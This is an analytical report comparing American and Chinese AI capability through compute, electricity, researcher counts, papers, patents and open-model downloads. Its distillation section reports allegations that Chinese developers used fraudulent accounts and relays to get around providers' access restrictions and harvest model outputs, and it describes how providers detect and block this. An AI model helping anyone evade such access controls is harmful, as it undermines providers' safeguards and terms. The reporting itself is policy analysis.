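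Signal delay should not stop Chinese firms from using distant chips for large training runs. The heavy traffic in training is between chips in the same data centre, and the developer can be anywhere. ChinaTalk cites the delay as a reason to doubt that firms can do this, but one of its readers objected that it should be no obstacle. Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad are probably a bigger problem.

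Rented compute is also easier to cut off than owned compute, as a US rule of November 2026 on overseas access has shown. *Recursive Self-Denial*, by the China research firm Rhodium Group, compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent. It projects that the US total will be six times the Chinese one in 2027, or twelve times if the United States stops smuggling and unregulated renting and withdraws the H200 licences. This implies that about half of the compute available to Chinese firms in 2027 would come through those three routes.

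### Why the models are closer than the chips

If the American stock of AI computing power has grown as fast as the world's, China's stock is now about as large as America's was two years ago. Yet Chinese models have recently been only about six months behind American ones.

Part of the explanation is that only some of a country's stock of AI compute is used to train models. The five leading American developers used less than a third of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and OpenAI used only about half of its share for research and training. The gap between individual laboratories is therefore smaller than the gap between countries. Parrack's example used a ratio of 3.5.

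Faster progress in algorithms also shortens the time lag that a given gap in chips produces. If ability depends on effective computing power, and that power grows by a factor *g* a year, a laboratory with *r* times less of it trails by log *r* / log *g* years. Suppose hardware grows 2.6-fold a year and algorithms become four times as efficient each year, as Amodei guessed. Then *g* is about 10, and a 3.5-fold gap amounts to a little over six months. That is close to the measured lag, but partly by luck, since the older estimate of 1.68 for algorithms gives ten months. The calculation also assumes that both sides have equally good algorithms, but a follower may have worse ones or may save effort by copying.

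Skill can make up for some of the shortage. According to The Decoder, SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel credited Kimi K3 to a small, extremely talented team whose research compensated for much of its compute deficit. He added that Chinese companies can easily rent chips abroad.

A single training run also needs only a small part of a country's stock. Epoch AI calculates that a laboratory with a million H100-equivalents could carry out dozens of runs the size of GPT-4's at once. China has enough chips for a run of that size, so the shortage affects other uses of computing power.

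A country's stock of computing power most directly limits how many copies of a model it can run. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and does not fit on a standard server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, so every copy needs a larger system. Feith notes that leaders of Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have all spoken publicly of limited access to compute. China's H20s ease the problem because they are good at running models. But Epoch AI finds that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, much faster than raw computing speed, because newer chips are better suited to running agents. Most of those chips go to the United States, so a count in H100-equivalents may understate the American advantage in running agents.

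Having fewer chips also limits experiments. In 2024, OpenAI used most of its research compute to try out ideas and a minority for final training runs. A laboratory with fewer chips can still complete the final run, but it tests fewer ideas beforehand. This matters less to a follower than to a leader because, as Lambert noted, catching up takes fewer resources than inventing the next method.

The gap could become apparent if future models need much larger training runs. A run that takes 100 days on Colossus 2 would take almost four years on Horinger. Chinese developers could spread the work over several sites or rent chips abroad, but either would be harder than using one large data centre.

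### Electricity

China's clearest physical advantage is electricity. It generates more than 10,000 terawatt-hours a year, twice as much as the United States and an average of over 1,100 gigawatts. If all 1.8 million H100-equivalents in China were as inefficient as Horinger's, they would need about 3.8 gigawatts, or roughly 0.3 percent of that average. The American stock, at OpenAI's efficiency, would need about 16 gigawatts, or roughly 3 percent of American generation. *US vs China* therefore argues that a lack of power limits American expansion in ways it does not limit China's.

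Abundant electricity lets China tolerate inefficient chips. Horinger uses about twice as much power per unit of compute as OpenAI's fleet, which would be a serious handicap in Virginia but matters much less in Inner Mongolia.

However, China cannot make up for a shortage of chips with more electricity. Doubling the power supply at Horinger would not add any computing power unless Huawei could also deliver more processors and memory. Spare generating capacity is therefore a poor indicator of China's present AI compute, though it shows how fast the country could expand if its chip supply improved.

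A commenter on *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a forum discussion, thinks China has a very serious chance of overtaking the United States after 2030, when American power shortages may be worse. That forecast also depends on China mastering the most advanced chipmaking machines by then. Epoch AI tested a deliberately optimistic case in which China's production of high-bandwidth memory grows 18-fold from the end of 2026 to the end of 2030. In that case, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, still less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

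## Distillation and other ways a follower stays close

Chinese developers have far fewer chips than American ones but trail by only about six months, partly because they can build on work American developers have already done. The measured lag shows the current gap, but not how far behind China would be without American research, chips and models.

*"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates China's homegrown capability from what it derives from the United States. The homegrown part comes from Chinese chips, researchers and data. The derived part includes smuggled chips, purchased practice tasks for training models, returning researchers, espionage, the use of American models in daily work, and distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model.

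The distinction matters most if American developers slow down on purpose. If China's progress is mostly homegrown, it would continue at the same pace and the gap would close. If it mostly derives from American work, it would slow down too, because Chinese developers would have fewer new American models to copy.

### What a follower can reuse

A follower can skip the leader's failed experiments. Suppose only one of ten promising ideas works, and each takes a month to test. The leader needs five and a half months on average to find the right one, while a follower that reads about it in a paper needs one. Just knowing that a result is possible also helps, because the follower can commit scarce chips to the search without fearing that there is nothing to find. OpenAI published little about how it had trained o1-preview, but DeepSeek released its own reasoning model four months later.

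Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that many of the most notable innovations, including modern language models and reasoning models, came from OpenAI and Google, which have plenty of chips. Epoch AI sees no reason to expect developers with few chips to innovate faster, so they are more likely to keep up by copying others' innovations.

Developers can gain knowledge by hiring each other's staff, but the United States has the advantage in hiring. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power, and the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay.

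Waiting also reduces the computing power a follower needs for training. If Amodei's guess of a fourfold yearly gain in efficiency is right, a follower that has learned the better methods can match a model six months after its release with half the computing power used to train the original.

### How distillation works

In the original technique, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in 2015, the student model learns to match the probabilities that the teacher model gives to every possible output. For a language model, that would mean the probability of every possible next word, but companies that sell access to a model usually provide only its text. As Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains, most people now use "distillation" for training on that text. The student learns to predict the teacher's answer one token at a time, by reducing

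loss = −Σ log *p*(*w*ₜ | question, *w*₁ … *w*ₜ₋₁),

where *w*ₜ is token number *t* of the teacher's answer and *p* is the probability that the student gives it. A lower loss means that the student has become more likely to write such an answer itself.

For *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), published by AsiaOne, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. It found a small example of distillation from 2024, when researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

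Even a small number of examples from a teacher model can help a student model because they make its later training more productive. In DeepSeek's method for R1, a model learns nothing from a question if all 16 of its answers are wrong. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 1.6 percent chance of getting at least one right answer in 16. If the teacher's examples raise its success rate to one in ten, that chance rises to 81 percent, and the student can then improve by learning from its own attempts.

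Distillation probably helps less on tasks unlike those in the teacher model's examples. The student model is trained on the teacher's answers to certain questions, but it doesn't receive the teacher's parameters or the broad training behind them. In a long task, the student may make a mistake that the teacher would have avoided, and then it has no example of how to recover.

The Decoder cites Kimi K3 as an example of this pattern. The model did well on general tests but trailed far behind the best American models in the British and American cyber tests. Anthropic blocks advanced requests for cyberattacks, so a developer copying its Claude models would collect few examples of them. This explanation is plausible, but Kimi K3 may simply be weaker on very hard tasks of every kind, and it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

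Distillation explains a later Chinese model less well. In September 2026, an American developer reported that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected partners five months earlier. Unless Z.ai got around those restrictions, it must have developed much of this ability itself.

### The evidence on scale

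In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June it also attributed 28.8 million exchanges to operators linked to Alibaba. In September it raised the total to nearly 200 million, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026).

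OpenAI told the House China Select Committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs, according to Just Security. In October, The Information reported in *OpenAI's Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China's AI Labs* that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied on OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra.

Nobody outside the companies can check the counts. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the American think tank SCSP, calls them allegations by the providers. Much of the traffic passes through relays that hide who is asking, and SCSP notes that using a relay does not prove a customer is distilling. Some of the exchanges may have been engineers getting ordinary help with code.

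Reuters' documents are better evidence that the practice is widespread, because Chinese researchers and companies wrote them. They describe software that automates distillation and specialist workers who prepare the training material. But the published examples mostly concern small models built from older American ones such as GPT-4o, and they reveal little about how Moonshot or DeepSeek trained their best models.

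In a joint report of November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House China Select Committee found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and that American firms help supply the training data. The committees received classified briefings, so the public cannot weigh all their evidence. They also consulted American developers, who compete with the accused companies.

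### The main reason, or one of several?

An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. At a meeting in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no firm commitment. Anthropic calls distillation a legitimate method that developers routinely use on their own models, but objects to the fraud and the breach of its terms.

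Several independent writers also think Washington exaggerates the role of distillation. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) accepts that outputs from frontier models are an excellent start for training a model to reason, but argues that they are far from the main driver of Chinese progress and that losing them would not do massive harm. Nathan Lambert credited Kimi K3 to good work on every part of the model. His *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* adds that strong open-weight models can now serve as teachers, and may be easier to distil from because developers can modify them. These models make access to Claude or GPT less necessary, but they are only a partial substitute because the best of them are Chinese and cannot teach what only American models can do.

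The numbers fit the sceptics better than they fit Washington. Anthropic attributed 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. If distillation were the main driver, MiniMax should have been the strongest of the three and DeepSeek far behind. In fact DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored close to Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 in April, and MiniMax set no Chinese record on Epoch AI's index in the year to July. (DeepSeek may have relied on other teachers, or hidden its traffic better.)

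Timing also limits how much of a model's capability can come from distilling any one teacher. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 to improve Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 only five weeks before Kimi K3 came out. Fable 5's outputs could have improved the last stages of training, but Moonshot must have built most of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, before Fable 5 was released.

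Even so, distillation may have kept China's lag from growing while American progress sped up, and SCSP is right that benchmark scores alone cannot separate copied ability from China's own.

### The restrictions of November 2026

In November 2026, Chinese developers began to lose access to American chips and to American models for distillation at almost the same time, creating something close to a natural experiment.

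A US rule that took effect on 19 November restricts the chips Chinese companies rent abroad. Anyone who supplies American chips to a data centre outside the United States now needs an export licence if the centre gives companies from China and other embargoed countries more computing power than about 750 H100s or 330 B200s (Cornelißen, 2026, *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*). On 750 H100s, DeepSeek's 2024 training run for V3 would have taken about five months instead of two, and Kimi K3 has four times as many parameters as V3.

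Meanwhile, OpenAI and Anthropic became better at detecting and blocking distillation. Reuters reported the effects a week after the rule began (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November, but released the smaller GLM-5.4 instead. One person said that the safeguards were partly to blame for the delay, and that the new rule could push GLM-5.5's release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

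Moonshot is more exposed to the rule because it trains its models on computing power rented abroad. If it loses that access entirely, it expects major releases to come twelve or more months apart instead of six, which would delay Kimi K4 to around mid-2027. It had already cancelled a $150 million deal for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia. That sum would rent about 2,400 B300s, a type of Blackwell chip, for a year at the late-November price of $7.19 an hour each.

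According to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026), Moonshot has begun distilling Google's and Meta's models, is looking for chips to rent in Europe, and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Z.ai has partly switched on a data centre of its own that runs on Chinese chips.

These reports rely on a few unnamed sources, and developers of very large models often miss their targets for ordinary reasons. Z.ai's delay also began before the rule took effect, so it is better evidence about the defences against distillation than about chips.

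### Where the nine months comes from

The News International reports that in October DeepSeek's own researchers estimated that they were roughly three to six months behind the best American models, and thought the lag could grow to nine months if they lost all access to distillation. The estimate probably first appeared in The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips*.

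The nine months is therefore a forecast for one developer under one condition, not a measurement. Ahmed's figure of up to nine months matches the forecast, but it doesn't show that the lag had already grown by late November. The condition also hasn't been met, since Moonshot has found new teacher models.

The estimate is still the most informative evidence about how much distillation matters, because it comes from people who know how DeepSeek trains its models and have little reason to exaggerate their dependence on it. If they are right, distillation cuts their lag by between a third and two thirds, but they would be only nine months behind without it.

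In July, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, estimated that China trailed the US in AI by six to 18 months and blamed limited computing power rather than a lack of talent, according to Li (2026), in *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*.

### What each account predicts for 2027

Only DeepSeek's researchers gave a number for a future without distillation, but the other accounts also imply predictions. The figures below start from a six-month lag and assume the restrictions hold.

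| Main reason China stays close | Implied lag in late 2027 | Which developers fall back |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Nine months or more | Z.ai about as much as Moonshot |
| China's own research and engineering | About six months, after a temporary rise | Small developers for a time, large ones hardly at all |
| Access to computing power | Up to ten to twelve months | Moonshot more than Z.ai |

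The last row applies the formula from the comparison of chip stocks. Rhodium Group projected that cutting off rented chips, smuggled chips and licensed H200 sales would halve the computing power available to Chinese firms. Losing half adds 3.6 months to the lag if effective computing power grows tenfold a year, or 5.6 months if algorithms improve more slowly, at the older estimate of 1.68 times a year. The November rule alone would have a smaller effect, which might fade. Experts quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026) expect the restrictions to hurt in the short term but strengthen China's incentive to develop its own chips.

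Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts the temporary rise and expects a cut-off to hurt independent developers most. Companies such as ByteDance and Xiaomi have large stores of data from their own products. But ByteDance rents many chips abroad, so it could fall behind under the new rule even if it never needed the outputs of American models.

A national lag of ten months would fit both the distillation and computing-power accounts, so comparing the lag across developers and tasks will be more informative. Losing distillation should widen the gap most in coding, reasoning and tool use, which the alleged campaigns targeted. A chip shortage should hold models back more evenly and lengthen the time between large releases. One model will not be enough to distinguish the two accounts, because the error in a single score is equivalent to about seven weeks of lag.

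A lag that stays near six months would count strongly against Washington's view only if the defences against distillation had worked. If Moonshot can learn as much from Google's and Meta's models as it did from Anthropic's and OpenAI's, Chinese developers will still be relying on American models.

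## Counts of researchers, papers and patents

Counts of talent and research mostly support Liang Wenfeng's view that China is short of computing power rather than talent. More leading AI researchers now appear to work in China than in the United States. China also publishes more AI papers and receives six times as many AI patents. American models are still ahead, so either these counts are misleading or something else, such as computing power, matters more.

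### One researcher, three countries

The best-known count of talent comes from MacroPolo, a think tank that has since closed. *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) and an earlier edition sampled researchers with papers accepted at NeurIPS, the largest and most prestigious AI conference. Both editions recorded where each researcher earned a first degree, attended graduate school and worked.

NeurIPS accepted 22 percent of submitted papers in 2019 and 26 percent in 2022, so MacroPolo treats people with accepted papers as roughly the top 20 percent of AI researchers. This inference is loose because someone who submits five papers, each with a 20 percent chance, has a 67 percent chance of getting at least one accepted.

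The three criteria can assign the same person to three countries. A researcher who took a first degree in Shanghai and a doctorate in Pittsburgh, and now works in London, is Chinese by first degree, American by graduate school and British by workplace. If the researcher moved to Beijing, China's count by workplace would rise, but the counts by first degree and graduate school would not change. MacroPolo uses the country of the first degree as a stand-in for country of origin, which misclassifies a Chinese citizen who went to college in California as American.

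The newest study to use this method is The Economist's *China’s lead in the battle for AI talent*, which examined 600 randomly chosen papers from NeurIPS 2025. These are the shares of authors at the three conferences, in percent:

| Conference | First degree in China | First degree in US | Works in China | Works in US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 29 | 20 | 11 | 59 |
| 2022 | 47 | 18 | 28 | 42 |
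| 2025 | 51 | 12 | 37 | 32 |

In 2019, more AI researchers already had a first degree from China than from the United States. The number working in China passed the number working in the United States only in 2025, and this count matters more for what a country's laboratories can build.

China's workplace share grew because its universities trained more of the field and more of their graduates stayed. In 2019, 29 percent of authors had Chinese first degrees, and 37 percent of that group worked in China. Those who stayed made up about 11 percent of all authors, which was nearly China's whole share. By 2025, 51 percent had Chinese first degrees and 68 percent of that group worked in China, making up about 35 percent of all authors. The two changes contributed almost equally, each multiplying the figure by about 1.8.

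The American share fell, but the number of American-based authors did not. NeurIPS accepted 1,428 papers in 2019 and roughly 5,000 in 2025. If the number of authors grew at the same rate as the number of papers, about twice as many worked in the United States in 2025 as in 2019, and about twelve times as many in China.

China's five-point lead by workplace may fall within the margin of error. The Economist's sample of 600 papers has almost 4,000 authors. If each author had been sampled independently, the margin of error on the lead would be about 2.6 points. But co-authors often work in the same country, and if they always did, the margin would be 6.6 points.

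The sample also leaves out people who don't publish. The Economist notes that Chinese academics often need papers at top conferences to be promoted, while leading American researchers increasingly work in secretive laboratories. If all of China's top researchers published and one in seven of America's did not, the two countries would have the same number of top researchers.

The Economist projects that twice as many top researchers could be based in China as in America by 2028. For that to happen, China would have to keep gaining about nine points every three years, as it did between 2022 and 2025. It gained 17 points in the previous three years, so its rise is already slowing.

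A political dispute may distort the 2026 comparison. In March 2026 the organisers of NeurIPS said they could not accept submissions from organisations under US sanctions, and Chinese scientific associations called for a boycott (The Star, *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference*, 2026). The China Association for Science and Technology ended its funding for scholars attending that year's conference and stopped accepting NeurIPS 2026 papers as representative achievements in applications for its grants (*Statement*, 2026). The organisers clarified their policy, but a fall in China's share in 2026 would be poor evidence that its research had weakened.

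Broader counts of AI talent can produce different leaders because some exclude China. Stanford HAI's AI Index chapter *Research and Development* (2026) ranks the United States first, with about 220,000 authors and inventors, but it uses data from Zeki, a company that tracks talent only outside China. Digital Science, another data firm, includes China and finds more active AI researchers there than in the United States, Britain and Europe combined, although 47 percent of China's are students, compared with about 30 percent in the West.

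### Who stays and who goes home

Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, followed up the 100 researchers, out of 675 in MacroPolo's first sample, who had a first degree from China and were at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere.

A follow-up of people who had arrived by 2019 cannot measure how well American institutions still attract new Chinese researchers. The Economist finds that 28 percent of Chinese NeurIPS authors with foreign graduate degrees had returned to China by 2025, up from 12 percent in 2019. That group includes recent graduates and people who studied outside the United States, so the figure doesn't contradict the 87 percent.

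A count of researchers also doesn't measure how much one person can matter. Yang Zhilin, one of the ten who went back, took a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and founded Moonshot in 2023. If he had stayed, the count would have been 88 instead of 87, but Moonshot's model Kimi K3 might not exist.

In a study for the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart examined the people behind DeepSeek's models. Their June 2026 update covers all seven of the company's main papers, from its first to V4. The papers have 356 authors, and Johnston and Zegart could trace the affiliations of 271. Of these, 145 (53.5 percent) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions.

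Since 85 authors are untraced, the true share could be from 41 to 65 percent. Even at the low end, China can train many of the people it needs for a near-frontier model. American experience was still valuable, or at least common among the most successful. The 80 authors who had ever held an American affiliation were the most cited group, averaging 4,108 citations each, and most of them now work in China. Johnston and Zegart's original study, *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, found that 63 percent of those with American ties had spent only one year in the United States.

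Only ten of the 31 people who worked on all seven DeepSeek papers had purely Chinese careers, a smaller share than among the authors as a whole. The Economist reports that none of the core contributors to R1 held a foreign degree. The findings may differ because the two groups are not the same people, or because a year abroad as a visiting student creates a foreign affiliation without a degree. "Home-grown" fairly describes where DeepSeek's researchers studied, but is less accurate about where they have worked.

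American laboratories depend on Chinese education too. About 35 percent of the 2025 NeurIPS authors at American institutions had earned their first degree in China, as many as had earned it in the United States. Metz and Tan (2025) reported in *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* that seven of the 11 researchers Meta named when it announced its Superintelligence Lab in June 2025 had been born in China. Counting researchers by the country of their first degree therefore adds some of the people who build America's frontier models to China's total.

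Neither country's elite is a good guide to its wider workforce. The White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025) found that China produces more bachelor's and doctoral graduates in AI-related subjects than the United States, and that its numbers are growing faster. Those graduates are more relevant than the elite to Ding's argument about spreading AI through the economy, though Ding also cares about how well they are trained.

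### Papers

The gap in research papers ranges from a large Chinese lead to a small American one, depending on the measure:

| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| All AI papers, 2024 | 17.8% | 7.3% |
| Citations of AI papers, 2024 | 20.6% | 12.6% |
| Contributions to the 100 most-cited papers, 2024 | 41 | 46 |
| ICLR 2026, full counts, top 50 institutions | 44% | 32% |
| ICLR 2026, fractional counts | 28.1% | 28.3% |

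The first three rows are from Stanford HAI. The last two cover the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), another leading AI conference, and are from an analysis by the computer scientist Dmytro Lopushanskyy, which the South China Morning Post described in *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026).

The total number of papers is the least useful of these measures for judging who can build the best models. India, with 7.6 percent of all papers, is slightly ahead of the United States. The count also covers only papers in English, and 39 percent of those from 2024 have no known country. Among papers whose country is known, China's share is 29 percent and America's is 12 percent. America's share of all papers fell by three percentage points in a single year, but the number of papers with no known country jumped that same year, so much of the fall may be an error in the records.

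Citations are meant to show which papers other researchers found useful, but researchers tend to cite work from their own country, which favours countries that publish a lot. Suppose one country publishes 300 papers and another publishes 100, and each paper cites eight papers from its own country and two from the other. The larger country receives 2,600 citations and the smaller one 1,400, even though the smaller country receives three times as many from abroad (600 against 200).

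The list of the 100 most-cited papers shows which countries do the most influential work. The United States contributed to 64 of them in 2021 and 46 in 2024, while China's count rose from 33 to 41. A paper with authors in several countries counts once for each, so the ten leading countries and territories had 155 contributions to the 100 papers in 2024.

The method of crediting joint work matters even more at conferences. For example, a paper might have authors at Tsinghua University, Zhejiang University and Stanford. Full counting by institution, as in Lopushanskyy's widely shared chart, gives China two credits and the United States one. Stanford HAI counts each country once, so both get one. Fractional counting divides a single credit among the institutions, so China gets two thirds and the United States one third. If only the first author's institution counts and the first author is at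 Tsinghua, China gets the full credit.

For ICLR 2026, full counting gives China about 1.4 times as many credits as the United States, while fractional counting gives the two countries almost exactly the same number. Full counting would produce this difference if Chinese papers typically involved more institutions. For example, if each Chinese paper had three Chinese institutions and each American paper had two American ones, equal numbers of papers would give a ratio of 1.5. The two results are not perfectly comparable, though, because the full counts cover only the 50 largest contributors, while the fractional counts seem to cover all of them.

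Fractional counting is fairer for comparing national totals, since each paper counts once however many partners it has. But it doesn't correct for authors with two jobs. Praas, Spanz and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Beijing to San Francisco* that many leading authors at NeurIPS now hold both a university post and a position at a major AI laboratory.

All these measures miss work that companies keep private. Industry alone wrote 19 of the 100 most-cited papers in 2022 and six in 2024. Yet in 2025 industry produced more than 90 percent of the models that Epoch AI considers notable. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek have published their methods in much more detail than OpenAI or Anthropic, so counting papers probably understates American research at the frontier more than Chinese research.

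### Patents

China's lead is largest in patents. Of the roughly 131,000 AI patents granted worldwide in 2024, 74 percent were Chinese and 12 percent were American. In 2015, the American share was 43 percent and the Chinese share was under 20 percent. The gap is much smaller relative to population, with 7.0 patents per 100,000 people in China and 4.7 in the United States. South Korea has a higher rate than either, at 14.3.

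Counts of patent grants are stricter than counts of applications because an examiner must approve each grant, but they are slower to reflect new work because approval usually takes years. Neither count measures whether the inventions are valuable.

Subsidies weaken the connection further. If a patent costs 5,000 yuan to obtain and a local government pays 8,000 yuan for each one granted, even a worthless patent earns its owner 3,000 yuan. Chinese local governments paid such subsidies for years. In 2021 China's patent office told them to stop paying for applications that year and to phase out payments for granted patents by 2025, so the 2024 total still falls within the subsidy period.

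Filings abroad are a better test of value. A patent protects an invention only in the country that grants it, and an owner who wants protection elsewhere must pay for translation and another examination. Few owners would pay for that if the patent were worthless. But a Chinese company that sells only in China has little reason to file abroad even for a good invention, so this test undercounts China's useful patents.

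The order reverses when patents are ranked by citations. American patents receive 52 percent of the citations from later patents to AI patents granted since 2010, and Chinese patents receive 30 percent. Age explains only part of this difference. Many Chinese patents are too new to have been cited, but even about ten years after publication, 44 percent of Chinese patents remain uncited, compared with 19 percent of American ones.

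American patents are probably more influential on average, but the citation figures exaggerate the difference. Inventors mostly cite patents from their own country, and American law requires applicants to disclose the relevant earlier work they know of, which produces many citations. Stanford HAI finds that American filings frequently cite Chinese patents, far more often than Chinese filings cite American ones. If citations from abroad are the best sign of influence, this pattern favours China.

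Most AI patents have little to do with frontier models. The three that Stanford HAI gives as examples cover a way of allocating servers, a system for mapping natural hazards and a display for virtual-reality headsets. These patents are better evidence that companies are applying AI than that they can train a leading model.

### Notable models

Stanford HAI compares countries using Epoch AI's list of notable models. Epoch AI's staff select the models by hand, and a model can qualify by advancing the state of the art, being historically significant or attracting many citations. A model counts for a country if at least one author of the paper introducing it works at an institution there, so a model with authors in the US and China counts for both.

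For 2025, the chapter lists 50 American models, 30 Chinese and five South Korean. The chapter's web page lists 59 American and 35 Chinese models (Stanford HAI), presumably because Epoch AI had since added more. The ratio of American to Chinese models is about 1.7 to one in both.

Late additions are a bigger problem for trends. The Next Web reported that China's count of new models had doubled from 15 in 2024 to 30 in 2025. But in the chapter's own series, which includes models added later, the number of new models fell in 2025 in every major region. The apparent doubling probably comes from comparing a new count for 2025 with an old, incomplete count for 2024.

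The list also gives every model the same weight, so developers that release more often rank higher. OpenAI had 19 notable models in 2025 and Anthropic seven, though the two companies' best models were close rivals. Alibaba had 11 and Moonshot three, yet by November Moonshot had China's best model on Epoch AI's own capability index.

### Which counts anticipated the models

Patents have been the worst guide to frontier models. China's share of grants roughly quadrupled between 2015 and 2024, and it was far ahead by the end of that period, but in May 2024 its best model was still 14 months behind. Raw paper counts are little better, since India ranks above the United States on them. Even highly cited papers don't reliably lead to frontier models. Australia contributed to 14 of the top 100 papers in 2024, but Stanford HAI lists no notable models from it in 2025.

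The count of notable models and the benchmarks both show the United States leading and China a clear second. This agreement is almost guaranteed, because a model can qualify as notable by performing well on benchmarks. For the same reason, the count includes frontier models only after they appear and can't be used to predict them.

Of these counts, the number of top researchers working in each country has the best record as a predictor of AI capability. In 2019, fewer than a fifth as many NeurIPS authors worked in China as in the United States, but by 2022 the proportion had risen to two thirds. Anyone who took that rise seriously would have expected strong Chinese laboratories to follow and been less surprised by DeepSeek in January 2025. However, two countries and three conferences are weak evidence for a general rule, and China's developers also benefited from foreign chips and American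 research.

The same measure has been much worse at predicting which country would lead. China passed the United States on it in 2025, but the United States led by a wide margin on the hardest tests in late 2026. Computing power is a likely reason. The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China and slightly fewer top researchers, so it has roughly eight times as much compute per top researcher.

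## Downloads and derivatives of open-weight models

Chinese developers lack the chips to run their models for everyone who might want them, but users with suitable hardware can run open-weight models themselves. Chan credits open release with helping Chinese models catch up in global reach. The usual evidence for that reach is download counts from Hugging Face.

### What the site counts

Hugging Face hosts over 3 million public models, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a Chinese news article on Hugging Face's autumn report. Hugging Face records a download whenever a person or program requests a model's files, so a download may be someone trying the model for the first time or a program fetching it again, as some do every time they start.

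A derivative model is made by fine-tuning, merging or compressing an existing one. Its developer can name the parent model in a tag on the derivative's page, and researchers count these tags to see which models others build on.

Researchers assign each model to the country where the organisation that released it is headquartered. If a German company fine-tunes Alibaba's Qwen, downloads of that derivative count for Germany, unless the researchers credit them to the original model and therefore to China.

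### When Chinese models moved ahead

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks about 1,500 leading language models every day. Lambert and Brand's work grew out of a campaign for better American open models, so they have some interest in showing that America is behind. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) uses Hugging Face's internal records to study 851,000 models of every kind, including image and speech models, from June 2020 to August 2025. It counts at most one download of a model per user per day.

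| Measure | When Chinese models passed American ones | Latest figures in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Total downloads of leading language models | Late July 2025 | China 1.15 billion, US 723 million (March 2026) |
| Downloads of models less than a year old, without repeats | Year to August 2025 | China 17.1%, US 15.8% |
| New derivatives of leading language models | By May 2025 | China 70%, US about 26% (February 2026) |
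| Text processed on OpenRouter by the ten most used open models | By June 2025 | China 72.7% (January 2026) |

The second row comes from Longpre and colleagues, and the others come from Lambert and Brand. OpenRouter is a service that passes users' requests to many models and counts the tokens each processes.

The lead is much smaller in the second row, and over the whole five years the United States led with 27.5 percent of downloads to China's 6.3 percent. Longpre and colleagues attribute more than half of the recent downloads to neither country, because they assign no country to individuals or to online communities without a headquarters.

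The most quoted figure is that Chinese models received 41 percent of Hugging Face downloads in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5 percent for American models, according to daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race*. But Hugging Face (2026) also states that models without a clear country account for about half of all downloads, so the two countries cannot together have 77.5 percent of the total. Removing the unassigned downloads from Longpre and colleagues' figures gives China 40 percent and the United States 37 percent, almost the same as the quoted shares. The 41 percent is therefore probably China's share of downloads with a known country, and its share of all downloads would be nearer a fifth.

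### Which models people download

Most of China's lead comes from Alibaba. By March 2026, its Qwen models had 942 million downloads, about twice as many as Meta's Llama models. They had 154 million in February alone, more than double the combined total of the next eight major developers. In August, Fortune (2026) reported over 3 billion Qwen downloads in six months, compared with 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta so far that year.

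The totals for individual models on 23 May 2026, from Lambert and Brand, show how much size matters:

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Alibaba | 2 billion | 207 million |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta | 8 billion | 152 million |
| gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI | 20 billion | 68 million |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | 120 billion | 38 million |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 671 billion | 25 million |
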